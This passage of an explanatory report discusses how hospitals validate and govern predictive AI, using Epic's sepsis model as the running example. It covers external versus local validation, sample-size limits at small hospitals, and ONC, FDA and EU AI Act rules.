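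In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), the federal health IT office reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, 86% used them, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Of the hospitals using models, 82% reported evaluating them for accuracy and 74% for bias. These evaluation rates are much higher than those Nong and colleagues found for 2023, but the two sets of figures may not be comparable because Nong and colleagues counted only tests on a hospital's own data.

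Both sets of figures probably make hospitals' testing look better than it is. The hospitals reported the figures themselves, and a yes is weak evidence of a good test. A hospital that reviewed 30 alerts and one that ran a six-month silent trial could both truthfully say that they had evaluated their model.

### What should a test aim at?

Researchers also disagree about which test a hospital should want. The traditional answer is external validation, on the grounds that good performance at hospitals that supplied no training data is some reason to trust a model.

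In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) reject the goal of a model that works everywhere. They doubt that a model has to do so to be worth using, because hospitals differ and each one changes its treatments, software and coding over time. Requiring every model to work everywhere can mean discarding some that would help patients in one place. The researchers would rather find out when, how and why a model works.

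The model from the invented hospital D, where doctors measure lactate only when they are worried, had an AUROC of 0.87 there and 0.75 at hospital E, which tests everyone. Futoma and colleagues would not call the model defective, because it is meant for D, and they would see its failure at E as a problem only for E.

This is true but incomplete. A hospital's patients gain nothing from a model's accuracy elsewhere, but part of the 0.87 comes from detecting that a doctor is worried, which the doctor already knows. The model would also fail at D if D began testing everyone on admission. A failure at E therefore gives D useful evidence of what the model depends on.

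In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can properly call a model "validated", however many tests it has passed. Patients and the ways of measuring them differ from place to place and change over time, so a test describes one model in one setting during one period. Van Calster and colleagues still want extensive external validation, but to learn how much performance varies rather than to decide whether a model passes.

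The tests of Epic's version 2 show what this change of aim involves. If k hospitals have an average AUROC of m and a standard deviation of s, a rough 95% range for the next hospital is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here t comes from a standard table and is larger when there are fewer hospitals. The four health systems in the test by Wong and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Their average is 0.87, their standard deviation is 0.046, and t is 3.18. The resulting range is 0.71 to the maximum of 1, so four good results give only a rough prediction of the AUROC at a fifth hospital. Adding the results from Tufts (0.86) and Mass General Brigham (0.89) narrows the range to between 0.77 and 0.98. The calculation treats the six as a random sample tested in the same way, which they are not, so the true uncertainty is greater.

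Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, then repeat the test for as long as the model runs. A good result from another hospital or from last year would not be enough. They borrow the idea from software companies, which monitor their machine-learning systems continuously because the data keep changing.

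The proposal that hospitals should validate models locally is hard to dispute. Wong and colleagues also conclude that hospitals should do this for version 2, and Epic says it gives its customers similar advice. The disagreement is over whether local validation should replace external validation.

### Small hospitals have few cases

The first difficulty is sample size. The Mass General Brigham trial covered two academic centres, five community hospitals and two critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly rural. The table uses the Sepsis-3 definition and covers the trial's five and a half months. The last column shows the margin of error if a single average hospital of each type measured a sensitivity of 60%.

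| Type | Encounters | Sepsis cases | Cases per hospital | AUROC (95% interval) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 85,513 | 3,354 | 1,677 | 0.88 (0.87–0.88) | 2 points |
| Community | 101,766 | 2,376 | 475 | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 4 points |
| Critical access | 11,215 | 102 | 51 | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 13 points |

In six months, a critical access hospital could establish that the model performs better than chance, but not whether it catches half of the hospital's sepsis cases or nearly three quarters.

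Repeating the test is harder, because the hospital then has to detect a change. To have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 50%, it needs about 385 cases from before the fall and another 385 from after it. An average academic centre in this trial would collect 385 cases in about five weeks. A critical access hospital would need almost three and a half years, by which time the model, the staff and the record software might all have changed. Checks for bias are harder still, because they divide the same few cases into groups. Even across all nine hospitals, only 36 patients in the group labelled "multiracial or other" had sepsis.

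Hospitals are also short of staff to map the inputs, write the queries, review the records and decide what counts as sepsis. Free software, such as Epic's Seismometer package, can do some of the calculation, but staff still have to define sepsis.

Small hospitals could pool their results with those of similar hospitals that run the same model, as the two critical access hospitals in effect did here. This is sensible, but it gives each hospital a test mostly on other hospitals' patients. Pooling therefore again raises the question of how far a result from one place applies to another, which external validation was meant to answer.

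### A local test does not explain itself

Even at a hospital with plenty of cases, a good local result does not show why the model works. The imaginary program that detects only chest drains would pass a local test on archived X-rays every year and still be useless for an untreated patient.

Local tests also depend on how the hospital defines the outcome. A hospital that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes could keep getting good test results for version 1 of Epic's model without learning that the model mostly recognised patients whom doctors were already treating.

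Testing a model after launch is also difficult because a useful alert changes the outcomes used to measure its accuracy. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis and the system flags 60 of them. Early treatment prevents organ failure in 20 of the 60, so those 20 never meet the definition of sepsis. The hospital then counts 80 cases, of which the system flagged 40, and measures a sensitivity of 50% instead of 60%. The 20 patients whom the alert helped most are counted as false alarms. The hospital might then retrain or switch off a model that was helping patients.

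Alerts can also cause the opposite error if they prompt the orders that count towards the definition. A hospital can't tell the two errors apart from recurring tests alone. It could withhold alerts for a random share of patients and compare the groups, but it would have to justify doing so once it believed that the alerts worked.

Local tests cannot fully replace tests at other hospitals. A hospital choosing between models needs to know how each has performed elsewhere, especially at unusual hospitals, because failures there reveal what a model depends on. Once it has chosen a model, it must test that model on its own patients to learn how well it works for them. Van Calster and colleagues' position allows for both kinds of test, and the evidence on sepsis models fits that position better than it fits replacing outside tests with local ones.

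### US rules on record software

The 31 source attributes are about to be removed. They belong to a voluntary certification programme for health record software, run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. Hospitals need certified software for some Medicare schemes. According to the Federal Register (2025), the programme has had requirements for decision support since 2012. The rules on predictive tools replaced the older version of these requirements on 1 January 2025.

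In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and to drop the model cards. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. But it still drops the model cards and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep that work up to date.

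ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026. According to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The disclosure duty is therefore still law in early December 2026, with about three weeks left.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the official text, argues that lighter rules will give developers more time to support their customers and will increase competition. Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's view that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the committees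 that buy and oversee software, not clinicians.

The comments identify a weakness in ONC's first reason, because a purchasing committee has a use for a description of training data, although a nurse in the middle of a shift does not. ONC's critics would have a stronger case with evidence that committees actually used the cards.

Epic released version 1 of the sepsis model in 2018, so no such duty applied for its first six years. The rule covered both versions from January 2025, and its repeal will end that coverage after just under two years. Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large health system may manage that, but a small hospital has less leverage over Epic, which held 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget.

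The rule against discrimination, which implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, will remain. It applies to hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding, not to vendors. These providers must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Epic's version 2 uses age, so a hospital that runs it has this duty. But the rule would not require a hospital to fix a model that was equally inaccurate for everyone.

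### The FDA and decision-support software

The FDA regulates some software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

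Chest X-ray and microscope-slide classifiers fail the first condition, so those intended for diagnosis are devices. Whether a sepsis score is a device is less clear, because it uses ordinary entries in the record. The main dispute is whether a nurse who receives an urgent alert can really review how the model reached it, when the model uses dozens of inputs and hundreds of small decision trees.

The FDA's September 2022 guidance includes, among its examples of devices, software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a health professional. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, but it remained concerned about urgent decisions, which leave little time for review.

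On that reading, Epic's sepsis alert is a device, but version 1 reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. FDA guidance is not binding, and the agency had not published this view when Epic released the model. The FDA has since authorised at least one competing product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. One hospital can therefore use a sepsis product that the FDA has reviewed while another uses one that it has not.

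The FDA also has a procedure for models that change after authorisation. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The changes may differ from site to site, so a plan could cover adapting a model to each hospital.

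For version 2 of the sepsis model, such a plan might specify how many sepsis cases a hospital needs for training and what accuracy the retrained model must reach before it goes live. That would make the local test a condition of use rather than advice. The requirement would apply only if Epic sought authorisation for the model as a device. Version 1 had fixed coefficients, so a plan would have had little to cover.

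### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the causes of failure at new hospitals, but its main requirements have not yet taken effect. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the device. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment qualifies.

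The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, and tell users how accurate the system is and what could reduce its accuracy. The developer must also use training and test data that suit the geographical and functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who trained a sepsis model in three American health systems and sold it in Portugal would have to show that the data suited Portuguese hospitals.

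Hospitals have duties too. They must monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it, and make sure that any inputs they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties don't include running a silent trial, but a hospital would find it hard to meet them without some local testing.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers. HaystackID confirms that medical devices belong to the later group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment was in force by the end of July.

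The Act would not have covered Epic's sepsis score at its release, and it does not apply to American hospitals now. If Epic supplies the score in the EU as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the high-risk duties will apply from August 2028. A version that sorts emergency patients by urgency could fall under the earlier date, because the Act lists emergency triage separately. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so an old model with fixed coefficients could stay exempt for years.

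Under the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. Retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the developer planned for it in the original assessment. But if a hospital retrains a supplied model on its own initiative because it performs badly there, the hospital could become legally responsible for the result.
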